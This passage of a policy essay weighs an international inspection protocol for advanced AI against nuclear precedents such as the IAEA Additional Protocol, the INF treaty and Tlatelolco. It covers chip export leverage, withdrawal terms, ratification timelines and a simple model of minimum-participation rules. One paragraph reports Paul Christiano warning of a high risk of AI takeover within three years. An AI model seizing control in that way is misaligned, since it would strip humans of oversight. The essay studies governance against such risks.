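*International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), by Robert Trager and colleagues, proposes one version of an optional system, in which an international organisation certifies countries rather than companies. It would check whether a government had adopted minimum rules for civilian AI and was enforcing them. Members could then refuse to import goods made with AI from uncertified countries or to sell those countries specialised chips. The idea draws partly on audits of national aviation regulators.

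A few governments could start such a system without waiting for the rest. Their inspectors would learn to count chips and protect secrets in friendly data centres, and would have a tested method ready if a rival ever agreed to join. The IAEA gained similar experience from its field trials in the 1990s. Trade restrictions can also draw in reluctant states. The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer barred members from trading in the controlled chemicals with outsiders, and every country eventually joined.

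Chip suppliers have more influence over the countries that host data centres than reactor suppliers had over their buyers. Egypt could get reactors from Russia without accepting the Additional Protocol. A 500-megawatt data centre would need about 330,000 advanced chips, at 1.5 kilowatts each, and few sellers could supply that many. Bessent thinks China's chips are probably many years behind. If he is right, the United States, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands could make declarations and inspections a condition of sale, and most host countries would probably agree. The condition will become harder to enforce as Chinese chips improve.

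Washington cannot threaten to cut China off from the best American chips, because it already withholds them. China can buy nothing better than Nvidia's second-tier H200, and only under licence. In November the US Commerce Department tightened the rules further, including on foreign data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. Washington could offer better chips in return for inspections, but Bessent regards the American lead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, so the administration would be giving up something it values highly. He also says China has ordered few H200s while it develops its own chips, which suggests that Beijing does not want to depend on American supplies.

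### Objections and replies

In a 2023 piece for the research institute Chatham House, Yasmin Afina and Patricia Lewis argued that the nuclear model would not work for AI. Critics of the comparison usually point out that software is much harder to define, measure and contain than uranium, though defenders can answer that chips, at least, can be counted. The political difference seems more serious. In the 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union wanted to keep their own weapons and have inspectors visit other countries, whereas an AI protocol would apply mainly to the two strongest powers.

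The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range nuclear missiles offers a better reply. For thirteen years, American inspectors lived outside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk and Soviet inspectors lived outside an American plant at Magna, Utah. Great powers will therefore admit a rival's inspectors to very secret places if the terms are equal. But that treaty was binding and had two main parties, so it supports a deal between Washington and Beijing more than an optional text open to everyone.

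A company that has spent billions of dollars on a model will not want to give foreign inspectors access to its weights, and an army will not want to reveal how much computing power it has. Supporters reply that managed access and sealed test computers can limit what inspectors learn, and that companies already admit outside evaluators. This is a reasonable answer for commercial secrets, although accepting Chinese officials is very different from accepting a non-profit that the company chose. It is weaker for military sites, where even the number of chips may be secret. Governments would probably exempt those sites, and each would suspect the others of moving their most worrying work there.

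Another objection is that the states of most concern will stay out. With the nuclear protocol, a refusal by a country with a large programme is at least some evidence that it has something to hide. If the United States or China refused an AI protocol, that would reveal very little, because everybody knows that both are training advanced models. A smaller country's refusal could reveal more. If its government had imported 50,000 advanced chips and would not declare where they were, suppliers would have good reason to stop selling to it.

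States could also leave, or stop cooperating, as Iran did. The NPT requires three months' notice of withdrawal. In about that time, the one-gigawatt data centre considered earlier could perform some 5,000 times the computation that Scher and colleagues would allow for a new model. Suppliers could cut off sales at once, but they could not recall chips already delivered. Negotiators could require a year's notice and have monitoring continue until the last day. A determined government could still expel the inspectors, but these terms would make an early expulsion an obvious breach and give other countries time to react.

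### Is there time?

The nuclear protocol's slow adoption is discouraging. Governments needed nearly six years after Iraq's confession to agree on the text, and nearly thirteen to reach fifty members. At that pace, an AI protocol begun in December 2026 would have a text in autumn 2032, fifty members in 2039 and a hundred in about 2045. The United States signed its own nuclear protocol in 1998 and brought it into force only in 2009.

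If the computation needed for a given level of ability kept falling during the negotiations at the yearly rate that Scher and colleagues cite, developers would need only about a six-hundredth as much by the autumn of 2032 as in 2026, so any threshold that negotiators chose at the start would be useless by the end.

Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, told a Toronto audience in November 2026 that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", Forbes Australia reported. If he is right, an optional AI protocol developed at the pace of the nuclear one would arrive about three years too late, even as a draft.

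In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan accept that AI is transformative and will keep improving quickly, but they expect its effects to come more slowly because people and organisations will set the pace. On that view, governments might have time to build a protocol step by step. Their argument also makes inspection less central, because they call society's resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks.

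Trial inspections in willing countries can start before this disagreement is settled, because they cost little and would be useful on either timetable. But governments that take Christiano's warning seriously cannot rely on them, and need something that the United States and China could agree on within months.

The partial nuclear test ban of 1963 is a precedent for an agreement without inspectors. After years of deadlock over how many inspections to allow, American, British and Soviet negotiators finished the treaty in less than two weeks by leaving out underground tests, which needed inspectors. They banned only the tests that each side could detect from outside. A quick AI agreement might likewise cover only what satellites and sales records can reveal, such as the construction of very large data centres. It would miss a lot, but neither country would have to admit inspectors.

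A crisis could also speed up acceptance, though the first signs are mixed. The Security Council held its first meeting devoted to the safety risks of advanced AI two months after the attack on Hugging Face, which is fast by UN standards. Company heads made proposals at the meeting, but the United States refused.

### Waiting for the United States and China

Each country's nuclear protocol takes effect separately, regardless of who else has joined. Governments could instead write a minimum-participation rule into an AI protocol, so that nobody is bound until certain states have ratified it. The NPT had such a rule, which required ratification by the United States, Britain, the Soviet Union and forty other states.

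Such a rule removes the fear of being bound alone. Suppose a government would gain $b$ if both it and its rival accepted inspection, and lose $c$ if it accepted and the rival did not. If it believes the rival will join with probability $p$, joining is worthwhile only when

$$p\,b - (1-p)\,c > 0, \quad\text{or}\quad p > \frac{c}{b+c}$$

If the loss from ratifying alone is four times the gain from both sides ratifying, a government must be more than 80 per cent sure that its rival will ratify before it is worth going first. Under a minimum-participation rule, the government loses nothing by going first, because its obligations start only when the rival ratifies too. Ratifying is then worthwhile if there is any chance that the rival will follow.

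The rule has no effect, however, on a government that would rather stay ahead than have both sides inspected. For that government, $b$ is negative. Trump's statement at the UN that the United States leads China "by a lot" and will keep it that way suggests that his administration has this preference. It might change its mind if it feared an accident more than it valued the lead, or if the lead shrank.

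Drafters would also have to choose the condition carefully. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change needed ratification by countries with 55 per cent of the industrialised world's carbon dioxide emissions, and took effect without the United States. On Epoch AI's rough figures, a rule requiring 55 per cent of the world's AI computing power would be impossible to meet without the United States but easy without China. To make both indispensable, the threshold would have to be above 85 per cent. Naming the two countries would be simpler, but would give each a veto. The 1996 treaty banning all nuclear tests names 44 states that must ratify it. Thirty years later it is still not in force, and the United States and China are among the states that have not ratified it.

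An AI protocol could let willing states begin before others join, as the 1967 Treaty of Tlatelolco did for its ban on nuclear weapons in Latin America. The treaty was to take effect only when every country in the region had joined, but any government could waive that condition for itself. Most did, while Argentina, Brazil and Chile remained unbound until 1994. Under an AI protocol, willing states would waive the condition for declarations and inspections and begin those at once, while limits on training would wait until both the United States and China had ratified.
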